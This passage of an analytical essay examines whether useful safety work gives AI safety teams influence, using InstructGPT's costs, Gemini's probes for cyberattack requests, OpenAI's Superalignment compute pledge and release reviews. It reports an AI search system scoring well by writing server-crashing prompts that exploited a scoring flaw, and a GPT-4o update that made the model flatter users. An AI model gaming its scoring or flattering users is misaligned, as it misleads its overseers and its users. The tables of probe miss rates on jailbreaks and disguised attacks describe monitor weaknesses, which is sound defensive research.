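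This is a clear case of adoption, but the order of events doesn't fit the usefulness argument well, because the team got its staff and chips years before it had anything to offer customers. Customers first used an early version of InstructGPT in January 2021, more than three years after the first paper. OpenAI must have funded the early work for some other reason, such as its leaders' belief that it mattered. The argument could still hold for the later period if the team's resources grew once its method was in the product, but Christiano's recollections include no staff or compute figures that would settle this.

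### What InstructGPT cost and what it gained

Before InstructGPT, OpenAI's customers used GPT-3, a text predictor without post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI post-trained GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank answers that the models wrote. The imitation stage used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000, and the reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 without human labels. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

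When both models had GPT-3's full 175 billion weights, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when the researchers put worked examples in GPT-3's prompt. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion weights to those of the full-size GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a text the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time and GPT-3 41 per cent.

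Aligning InstructGPT took little computing compared with training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues measured both in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 units. For the largest InstructGPT model, the imitation stage took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning stage took 60, together about 1.8 per cent of the GPT-3 figure. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model.

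Compute is only part of the alignment tax, though. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates performance taxes, where alignment makes a model worse at something, from development taxes, such as researchers' time and payments to contractors, and time-to-deployment taxes, which are delays before release. InstructGPT incurred all three. It did worse than GPT-3 on several standard academic tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text during reinforcement learning and training the model to keep predicting it. The model then beat GPT-3 on one test but still lagged on others. It also spent more than a year in beta, a delay that probably did OpenAI little harm because customers could use GPT-3 in the meantime.

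The figures also bear on Christiano's claim that imitation learning would have worked nearly as well. Contractors preferred the full method's answers to those of the imitation-only model 73 per cent of the time, which is a noticeable gap. But the reinforcement learning stage used about 12 times as much compute as the imitation stage, and contractors' preferences don't show what customers would pay for. On this evidence, RLHF was worth having, but a company without it could have sold a similar product.

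Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with models trained to follow instructions using published methods and public academic datasets. These models did slightly worse than OpenAI's imitation-only model, probably because academic tasks are not much like customers' requests, nearly half of which asked the model to write something. Part of InstructGPT's advantage therefore came from the customer prompts, which the company owned and would have kept even if the whole team had resigned.

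### Nanda's four criteria

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the people who decide what goes into a frontier model judge a safety method on four things: whether it works on a problem they care about, what damage it does elsewhere, how much it adds to the cost of running the model, and how hard it is to implement.

He said academics often overlook the damage a safety method can do to normal use. A monitor that blocks requests for help with cybercrime is no use if it also blocks normal traffic, and papers often omit this test. Running costs also vary widely, from almost nothing for adding some fine-tuning data to very high for running a large language model over every query.

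Nanda thinks the work of implementing a method is the consideration people most often forget. Anthropic once made a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, by turning up that concept inside the model. Nanda imagined doing the same at Google with the concept "be ethical". The extra arithmetic would be trivial, but someone would have to change highly optimised code that many other teams use to serve the model. Those teams would have to work out whether the change might break something of theirs, and some would object just because it might. A classifier that only reads the model's output meets much less resistance.

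InstructGPT did well on all four. It addressed a problem customers had. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so the new model cost no more to run than a GPT-3 of the same size, and OpenAI could run it without redesigning its serving software. The small model's success also suggested that the company could give customers better answers for much less money. Most of the implementation cost came earlier, when the alignment team built its infrastructure.

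Training GPT-3 to follow instructions had side effects that a product manager could mostly accept. OpenAI admitted that such a model may be easier to misuse. When researchers told the resulting model, InstructGPT, to be toxic, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. When they told it to be respectful, it produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3, and without either instruction there was no difference. It was no less biased on the two tests they used. So the improvement was large for the things customers would notice, and small or absent for some of the harms that product safety staff worry about. A lab choosing by Nanda's criteria could reasonably adopt such a method, but its doing so would be weak evidence of how much it would spend on other safety work.

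### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind's probes are a harder test, because they don't make Gemini better at what most customers use it for. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes meant to detect people asking the model for help with cyberattacks. Nanda and Shah advised the project, and Arthur Conmy, who runs Nanda's applied interpretability work, proposed it. A lab can train a model to refuse such requests, but attackers find ways around that. It can also have a second language model read every request, but this could double the cost of serving if that model is about as capable as the first.

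A probe needs much less computation because it reuses work the model has already done. Gemini represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A probe takes these lists from one middle layer and turns them into a score for how much the request looks like an attack. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results to get a score for each token, and averages the scores over the prompt.

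That average fails on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues hid harmful requests in whole code repositories, and the simple probe missed 99 per cent of them. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, ten suspicious tokens make up about a thousandth of one per cent of the average, so high scores on them hardly change it. The researchers instead averaged over a sliding window of ten tokens, giving more weight to the tokens the probe had learned to treat as important, and used the highest window score as the prompt's score. This probe missed 3 per cent. An older design trained directly on long prompts worked about as well, but its training was 22 times as expensive.

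The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models at the time, which they asked to judge the same requests. Both monitored requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash itself.

| Type of request | Errors by the probe | Errors by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
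| Harmless questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks hidden in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards) | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised within a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

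These results come from test sets that the researchers built, and the probes that Google runs on live traffic may do better or worse. Because attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false alarm rate on ordinary requests is tiny. If one request in 10,000 were an attack (an invented figure), then out of a million requests the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 78 would be real. This is why Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they chose how high a score should trigger an alarm.

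They also tested a way to reduce both kinds of error, in which the probe clears requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and passes the rest to a language model. With Flash as the language model, one version had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain, but the difference in cost is clear because a probe alone is more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than a language model.

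The researchers acknowledged that none of this does much against an attacker who keeps adjusting to the defence. But if the company's problem is to catch ordinary misuse cheaply, the probes pass Nanda's test of effectiveness, and they cost almost nothing to run. They also avoid most of the disruption to normal users he warned about. The obstacle was implementation, because a probe has to read numbers from inside the model while it is serving customers, which means changing the kind of shared code Nanda described. A separate group at Google, the Gemini Introspection workstream, did much of that work. Kramár and colleagues named 15 people who contributed to it, about twice as many as the paper has authors.

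According to the paper, the findings "informed" Google's deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. That is a weak claim, and it's unclear from it how closely the deployed probes resemble the ones in the table. Still, a safety team researched a method and the company put a version of it into its main product.

RLHF was adopted because it made a product that customers liked better, whereas probes made it cheaper to provide a safeguard that Google had probably already decided it needed, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the early warning for hacking ability in Google DeepMind's own safety framework. If so, Google wanted a monitor because of the framework, and the usefulness argument explains only why it chose probes over a more expensive one. A safety team that relies on making a required safeguard cheaper also needs somebody to keep the requirement in place.

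### Who decides what the method is for

Once a company has adopted an alignment method, someone has to decide what behavior to train with it. In RLHF, the instructions given to the people who compare answers determine much of this. At OpenAI, researchers wrote those instructions and answered contractors' questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a particular group of contractors, researchers and customers. They also noted that a customer might want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which isn't necessarily what those people want.

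The same training process would serve either aim. If a product group takes it over and rewards whatever users like in the moment, the model can learn to flatter them, as happened with OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o. So a safety team that hands over RLHF also gives up influence over how the model behaves, unless it keeps some control over what the training rewards.

For a probe, the equivalent is the threshold for raising an alarm. Counting a false alarm as ten times worse than a missed attack is a judgement about how much inconvenience to users is acceptable to stop a hacker. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but annoy more programmers. Whoever can change the threshold has a small but real decision right, and the team that invented the probe need not be the one that holds it.

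### Did adoption make the RLHF team stronger?

On an optimistic reading, adoption spread the alignment team's influence well beyond its own staff. The production work went to people already involved in the research. Lowe had worked on summarisation, and the InstructGPT paper describes the work as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team, with Lowe and Leike as team leads. This doesn't quite match Christiano's memory of a separate team, but both could be true if Lowe's group had split from Christiano's and stayed within a larger alignment group. Lowe and Leike also signed the product announcement. So for a while, alignment researchers ran a stage of training that OpenAI's main commercial models had to pass through, which is the position a team should want, going by Astley and Zajac's work on departments.

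People also took the method with them when they left. By the time the InstructGPT paper came out, Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he had founded, and his co-author Amanda Askell was at Anthropic. If the goal is for many labs to train models on human judgements of good behaviour, the method's spread was a great success, regardless of what happened to the original team.

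The same events also allow a pessimistic reading. A spin-out separates the safety researchers whose work the company needs now from those whose work it may need later. Lowe's group took the work that customers would notice. The researchers who stayed were studying how people could supervise AI systems on tasks too hard to judge unaided. That work may matter more for safety in the long run, but stopping it would not have delayed a release. Any bargaining power the safety team had gained from RLHF would have gone with the people who ran it.

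Irving left before the method was ready for a product and Christiano left a year before it became the default, yet OpenAI carried on and shipped it. That is fairly good evidence that the company didn't depend on either of them by then, even though they had led the work. It is much weaker evidence that the company could have done without the team, because Lowe, Leike and other experienced people were still there and did not all leave at once in 2022.

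OpenAI had also published the method in a series of papers, which made its developers easier to replace even as RLHF became more valuable. The evidence fits the pessimistic reading better on the team's leverage and the optimistic reading better on the spread of its ideas. People who argue for useful safety work often confuse the two.

### Can probes keep a team indispensable?

Probes might give safety researchers a more lasting role, because they need regular updates. A probe is trained on one model's internal numbers, so Google will generally have to train new ones when it releases a new model. Attackers will also change their methods. If each update needs new research, the company will keep needing researchers who understand how the model works inside.

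But a lot of that research may be easy to automate. Kramár and colleagues also gave the problem to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It started from an existing probe design and tried about 2,500 variations. The best one had an overall error of 2.5 per cent, against 2.6 per cent for the design that the safety team had invented and selected, and the difference was not statistically significant. AI systems have become much better at research since then, so a team shouldn't count on probe design staying difficult.

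The researchers did need skill to set up the search. In an early experiment on generating attacks to test the probes, AlphaEvolve scored well by writing prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring system counted a missing answer as a successful attack. The researchers had to notice the problem and change the scoring, and they found surprises like this common. So the scarce skill may shift from designing probes to deciding what counts as a good one and spotting misleading scores. Safety researchers are well placed to do that, but so are many good machine learning engineers.

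### Moving the people as well as the method

A company can also move safety staff into the group that uses their methods. Press reports in September 2025 said that OpenAI had moved its Model Behavior team, which worked on how its models come across to users, into post-training. In an undated job listing, OpenAI seeks someone for post-training work on the personality of AI agents, with "strong taste for model behavior" and the ability to explain why one answer feels thoughtful and another doesn't. The listing is consistent with the reported move, but it can't confirm when the team moved or on what terms, and it would look much the same if post-training had hired its own specialists from the start.

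It is also unclear whether Model Behavior counts as a safety team. Teaching a model not to flatter people reduces harm, but making it pleasant to talk to is ordinary product work, and the same people may do both. If the team did join post-training, it moved closer to decisions about what to reward. But its manager would have had many other demands to satisfy, and the team would have had less standing to object from outside if the company rewarded the wrong thing.

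OpenAI made a broader change in July 2026, merging its safety and research teams under one leader, according to a Wired report relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Mark Chen told staff that safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, was leaving. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* adds that his interim replacement, Saachi Jain, had led safety teams at the company before.

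The reorganisation could help safety work, because its leader, Glaese, now has authority over research and can get a method into training without having to persuade another department. It could also weaken safety work, because Glaese is now responsible for research progress too and may settle conflicts between the two without the chief executive hearing about them. The reorganisation doesn't seem to have happened because a safety method proved useful, so whether it helps or hurts, it is poor evidence for the argument that useful safety work brings influence. It does show that management can change a safety team's reporting lines even after the team's methods have been part of the product for years.

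## Compute: OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge to its Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new alignment research team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The company gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people and promised a fifth of its compute to the problem. Ten months later it disbanded the team, and people who knew the team's work said it had never received most of the promised compute.

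This case is the best public evidence on the third step of the usefulness argument, from dependence to resources. But the team was unusual in having a famous leader, a public promise and no product.

### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI opened *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) by promising to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which most readers would take to mean the new team. Further down, it promised the same 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". In the later passage, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute, from developing new methods to scaling them up for deployment.

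In the more detailed wording, OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence rather than to the team. The pledge covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it excluded anything the company bought later. OpenAI didn't explain whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not received, or how it would spread the compute over the four years.

Many people heard a simpler and larger promise. Introducing an interview with Leike for 80,000 Hours that August, Rob Wiblin said OpenAI would give the project over 20 per cent of its computational resources, which he believed made it the best resourced effort anywhere to align superintelligent systems. The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include future purchases. Leike used the narrower wording, "20% of the compute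 secured so far", in AXRP's *24* (2023), an episode of a podcast about AI risk research. But he also tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The team needed a lot of compute because it planned to automate its own research. People can't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are, so OpenAI expected methods such as RLHF to stop working on such systems. The team therefore wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person and run it on "vast amounts of compute". Before trusting this system, the researchers would have to find a way to train it on tasks that people can't easily check, search its behaviour and internal workings for problems, and test their methods on models they had deliberately trained to be misaligned. They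 would need compute throughout, and far more in the later stages.

### What the team received

A few days after Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which drew on half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute, and that the team got its chips from the company's regular quarterly budget and never came close to a total of 20 per cent.

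OpenAI's researchers can also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that come up between the quarterly budget meetings. Kahn's sources said that management routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune's request for comment.

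Management turned down the team's requests for more compute. These refusals are better evidence about the team's influence than the shortfall, since a new team might use little compute in its first year because it was still hiring or hadn't yet designed experiments large enough to need more. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

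The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that, according to four people, the Superalignment team's actual share was between one and two per cent of OpenAI's compute, much of it on the oldest chips. OpenAI denied that it had reserved better chips for profit-making work.

The age of the chips matters because newer ones do much more computation per hour. Suppose the team's chips ran at a third of the speed of the company's average chip. Then 2 per cent of the chips would do about 0.7 per cent of the computation. The reported share could therefore overstate what the team could do if the sources were counting chips rather than computation.

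Fortune's six sources and The New Yorker's four may overlap, so they shouldn't count as ten independent witnesses. Members of the team would have known how much computing power they received, but they may have had to estimate the company's total. Several had reasons to be angry, but they also had reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened the equity of former staff who criticised it, and Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or equity. I would be surprised if the true share had been anywhere near 20 per cent, because six people agreed that it wasn't, but the estimate of one to two per cent is less certain.

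### How much was 20 per cent?

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent a year for four years, or 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Because OpenAI's total compute was growing quickly, the size of the promise depended heavily on which was meant.

The table shows this with invented numbers. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and its total tripled every year. Each percentage is a share of the company's total for that year.

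| What the pledge might have meant | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenAI's total compute, in units* | *100* | *300* | *900* | *2,700* | *4,000* |
| A fifth of the July 2023 compute, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| The same fifth, mostly held back until year 4 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |
| A fifth of the July 2023 compute in every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
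| A fifth of all compute in every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

If OpenAI spread a one-time fifth evenly over the four years, the annual share of the company's compute would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, and the whole pledge would come to half a per cent of the four-year total. A listener who took Wiblin's introduction literally would have expected 40 times as much. Even if compute only doubled each year, the last year's share would be about 0.6 per cent.

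Even if the pledged compute was to be spread evenly, the team seems to have received less than it was promised. The table assumes that compute jumps once a year. If it grew steadily instead, OpenAI's total for the first year would be about 182 units, and the team's 5 units would be about 2.7 per cent of that. One to two per cent would then be between a third and three-quarters of the smallest regular amount that OpenAI could have meant.

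The most charitable reading of the pledge is that OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year. That would make some scientific sense, because the plan called for the most chips once an automated researcher existed to use them. It would also mean that the company had until July 2027 to deliver, and that a small allotment in the first year did not break the pledge. But this reading doesn't explain why management kept refusing requests from a team that had work ready to run, or why nobody gave the team a schedule it could plan around.

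### OpenAI's reply to the senators

On 22 July 2024, five US senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with twelve questions about safety and employment practices (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating.

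Their question left out the original promise's July 2023 limit, which made the commitment sound larger, and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, which made it easier to meet. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company was upholding a commitment to give safety at least 20 per cent of the compute it had secured, over several years. According to Kwon, OpenAI had meant from the start to count safety work done anywhere in the company, whichever team did it. He gave no figure for how much compute OpenAI had used for safety. Altman then posted that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 per cent of "the computing resources" to safety efforts across the entire company (NDTV, 2024). Taken literally, his version also has no July 2023 limit.

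Kwon's claim about the team was well supported. OpenAI had written in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so compute that another group spent on superintelligence alignment would have counted towards the pledge. His claim about safety in general is much harder to defend, because OpenAI described the new team's work in the same announcement as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and bias. If the pledge had always covered that existing work, it might have required little or no new spending.

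The broader definition also makes the pledge almost impossible to check. RLHF serves both safety and the product, so a company could reasonably count some or all of that training as safety. A lab whose safety work is mostly product-relevant could report a large safety share while using its compute as it would have anyway.

Rosie Campbell's reported testimony in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not include the share of compute that any safety team received. Campbell, who testified on 7 May, had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, a group concerned with the risks of AGI and the concentration of power in a few companies. Asked under cross-examination about the huge amounts of compute that AI development needs, she said that commercial products needed it but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's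 suit later that month (Tabios, 2026), but the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the company kept its compute pledge.

### Did the team go short because it had no product?

The Superalignment team was working on future systems and had nothing to offer the current product. Someone who believes that useful work brings resources can therefore cite the team's small share of compute as confirmation.

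The Superalignment team's treatment would support the idea that commercially useful safety work brings influence, rather than merely fit it, only if OpenAI's product-facing safety teams had done better, and hardly anything is public about what they received. OpenAI's 2023 announcement mentioned safety work on ChatGPT but not its staff or compute. The nearest figure is for InstructGPT, whose post-training used under 2 per cent of GPT-3's training compute, but that covers only one method, and a team's allotment would also have to cover failed experiments. The figure does suggest that a product-facing team could be very useful without many chips, in which case a small share would be weak evidence about its standing.

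Which teams survived is a cruder comparison. OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in May 2024 and, by Campbell's account, told the AGI Readiness team at the end of that year that it would be disbanded too. Neither team did work that customers would notice. Safety systems, a group closer to released models, still had its own head in July 2026. After Leike left, Altman and Brockman also described a future approach that, in Kahn's summary, emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make later models safe. This suggests that OpenAI preferred safety work that was close to a release. It doesn't show that the preferred teams had much compute, or that they could use it on questions they chose.

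(Campbell also testified that she heard about the end of Superalignment in late 2024. OpenAI had confirmed in May that it had disbanded the team, as Quartz reported at the time, so either she or the report of her testimony probably ran two events together.)

The history of the team's members fits less well with the argument that commercially useful work brings influence. Leike said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team, which had worked on InstructGPT, had joined Superalignment. If a commercial success earned its inventors lasting credit with management, these people should have had it, yet within a year of ChatGPT's launch their requests for chips were being refused.

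A more generous interpretation is that the pledge was itself the reward, and that OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to alignment researchers only because they had just helped make it famous. The timing fits this explanation. But the team's usefulness would then have led only to an announcement, because the chips themselves depended on quarterly budget meetings, which presumably focused on what the team would do next. By then other people at OpenAI could run RLHF, so the team couldn't use that skill to bargain.

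### Sutskever's standing, scarce chips and an unrealistic promise

Sutskever voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and never went back to work at OpenAI after Altman's return. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's difficulty in getting compute then worsened. They thought Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its share. People familiar with the team's work told Kahn that Sutskever had no access to it and no part in directing it, although some reports said he was still leading the team remotely.

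One source said instead that the team had been short of chips from the start. The two accounts could both be true if an early shortage got worse. But if the second is right, the team was already short of chips while Sutskever, its leader, was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a member of the board. Losing him would then explain why the shortage got worse but not why it began. Nobody in either account said that the team's research results had helped or hurt its case for chips.

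Scarcity must be part of the explanation, since OpenAI was short of chips and had to refuse some requests. The missing figure is how often management refused other teams. The Superalignment team's experience was ordinary if management turned down most flex requests from every group, but it reflected a decision about priorities if product teams usually got what they asked for. Even if the refusals were ordinary, reserving a fixed share in advance is meant to protect a project from this competition, and OpenAI's managers evidently didn't think the pledge obliged them to provide that protection.

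Murati reportedly said that the pledge had never been realistic. That is hard to reconcile with the smallest version of the pledge, which would have given alignment 5 per cent of the company's compute for a year and a shrinking share afterwards. This would have been a real sacrifice but hardly an impossible one. So either she understood the pledge as something much larger, as outsiders did, or the company was unwilling to spare even a few per cent. She had also helped to decide on the refusals, which gave her a reason to blame the pledge.

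Even if the promise was unrealistic, OpenAI benefited from making it. The announcement was also a recruitment advertisement for machine learning researchers, and Wiblin thought the 20 per cent was one reason it attracted so much attention. OpenAI got that attention in July 2023, before it would have had to divert chips from other uses.

Others put the outcome down to what OpenAI's leaders cared about. Fortune (2024) quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had taught Sutskever, as saying that people interested in safety, like Sutskever, wanted significant resources for it and that people interested in profits, like Altman, didn't. Hinton was giving an informed opinion from outside the company. Altman's own words are better evidence, though they come from two years later. He told The New Yorker, in an interview that Tech Brew quoted, that his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional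 AI safety. He promised only that OpenAI would go on running safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

Altman's lack of sympathy and the team's lack of a product would both lead us to expect a small allotment, so this case can't separate their effects. It counts against the idea that a public commitment can substitute for a sympathetic leader or a product. After Sutskever left, nobody who controlled the chips seems to have felt bound by the 20 per cent figure, and no outside body could enforce it.

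### Was it better to fold the team into the rest of research?

When OpenAI disbanded the team, which had numbered about 25, it moved the remaining members to other jobs in the company and said that other research groups would absorb their work. Critics took this as proof that OpenAI wasn't serious about safety. But two weeks after the resignations, Aaron Holmes reported in The Information that several AI safety experts thought separating Superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake all along, partly because it encouraged an us-versus-them attitude.

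Access to compute is a fairly strong argument for folding the team into other groups. A separate team has to compete for chips with the groups building the next model. An alignment researcher inside one of those groups can add an experiment to a training run that is happening anyway, and a manager whom the company already wants to keep happy makes the requests for more chips. Twenty-five people with perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the compute might well have gained access to more by joining those groups.

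But they might not have been able to spend it on the same questions. Campbell said that OpenAI offered members of the disbanded teams the chance to find other jobs there, and that she left because she saw no opening to do the work she wanted to do. The new group's deadlines could easily have left no time for someone to keep studying how to supervise superhuman systems. Holmes also saw reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority, since it appeared to put more power directly under Altman. The company's new Safety and Security Committee, which was to advise the board, consisted of Altman and three other directors.

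When OpenAI dispersed the Superalignment team across its research groups in May 2024, it also removed the only group in a position to complain about the 20 per cent. Fortune could report that OpenAI had not met the pledge because the team knew how much compute it had requested and received. After the dispersal, no single team could compare its allotment with the promise.

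## Decision rights: who can change, delay or stop a release

A lab can consult its safety staff on every release without giving them the authority to change, delay or stop one. Whether they have that authority becomes clear only when they disagree with management.

The value of a decision right depends on who controls the earlier steps, such as deciding whether a release needs a safety review and setting the launch date, which determines how long reviewers have. If the people responsible for the product control those steps, a safety panel can have a formal veto but seldom get the chance to use it.

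Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's releases between 2022 and 2025. Several of the accounts come from people who had fallen out with Sam Altman, so his replies and the company's matter too.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo

At a meeting in December 2022, Altman assured board members that a safety panel had approved various features of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Helen Toner, a director, asked for documentation of the approvals and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, one that let customers fine-tune the model for their own tasks and one that deployed it as a personal assistant. As another director, Tasha McCauley, left the meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned this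 to the board in many hours of briefing.

The next dispute was over GPT-4 Turbo, in 2023. According to memos that Ilya Sutskever compiled for the board, Altman told Mira Murati that the model didn't need safety approval, citing the general counsel, Jason Kwon. Murati asked Kwon, who replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative later said the matter was "not a big deal".

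That may be fair about the consequences, since none of these lapses caused a security crisis. But nobody had to overrule a safety panel in any of these cases. Microsoft released its version in India before the review was complete, and Murati and Kwon were trying to find out whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval. A panel has little authority if the chief executive can tell colleagues, rightly or wrongly, that it has already approved something or doesn't need to.

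After GPT-4 came out, Jan Leike wrote to members of the board that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission". He said the company put product and revenue first, capabilities, research and scaling second, and alignment and safety third. This was his own judgement, and he gave no figures. Leike had helped to lead the work on InstructGPT, so he had as good a claim as any safety researcher to have improved the company's products. He could take his concerns to the directors, but he still needed them to act against management to change the priorities. Years later, Altman defended himself in general terms, saying that he adapts because the field changes extremely quickly and that critics want a leader who never changes his mind.

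In 2019, Dario Amodei led OpenAI's safety team and also helped pitch a billion-dollar investment to Microsoft. He gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the deal. The top demand was to keep a clause in OpenAI's charter committing it to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI first. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone, which he thought made the clause worthless. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman doesn't remember this. If Amodei's account is right, helping with the deal got him a promise from Altman but no control over the contract.

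### The board's attempt to remove Altman

On paper, OpenAI's board had more authority than any safety team could expect. It controlled a non-profit with a legal duty to benefit humanity, and it could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. By autumn 2023 some of the company's most senior people doubted him. Murati told staff that year that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI, according to Nolan's *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025), which draws on earlier reporting by Karen Hao. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's request for comment.

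In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Within hours the investment firm Thrive suspended a planned deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares. Thrive suggested the deal would go ahead only if Altman returned. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to anyone who followed him, and a majority of the staff threatened to leave. Even Murati signed the letter demanding his return. Sutskever later testified that he changed sides because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed. Altman returned in less than five days, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

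This episode partly supports the usefulness argument, because OpenAI depended on its employees, and by acting together they reversed a decision that was formally the board's to make. Dependence seems to produce authority when enough people are willing to leave at once. But this authority belonged to the workforce as a whole, many of whom would have lost money if Altman had stayed away. Sutskever lost his position even though he was valuable to the company and one of the most admired scientists in the field.

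Altman's allies described his dismissal as a coup by effective altruists, whose movement includes many people worried about AI catastrophe. Sue Yoon, a former director, thought the board that fired him was simply too inexperienced. An outside law firm then reviewed the affair, and in March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman would stay. The company published about 800 words on a "breakdown in trust". Nobody wrote a full report, and six people close to the inquiry thought its design limited what would become known. Bret Taylor, one of the two new directors who oversaw the inquiry, called it thorough and independent.

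The board was not trying to stop a particular release, so the case is indirect evidence about safety reviews. But it shows that an authority is weak if people can use it only by putting the whole company at risk. A right to delay one model for a month would be much less drastic and so perhaps easier to enforce.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

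Both accounts could be true. The evaluators may have run every test that the company's rules required, and found nothing alarming, in less time than they wanted. But whoever chose the launch date limited how much they could find out. An evaluator who discovers something odd on the sixth day of seven has to ask for a delay with very little evidence, whereas one with a month can investigate first. Commercial usefulness had little bearing on this case, since the tests for catastrophic risks weren't meant to improve the product.

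### The sycophancy update of April 2025

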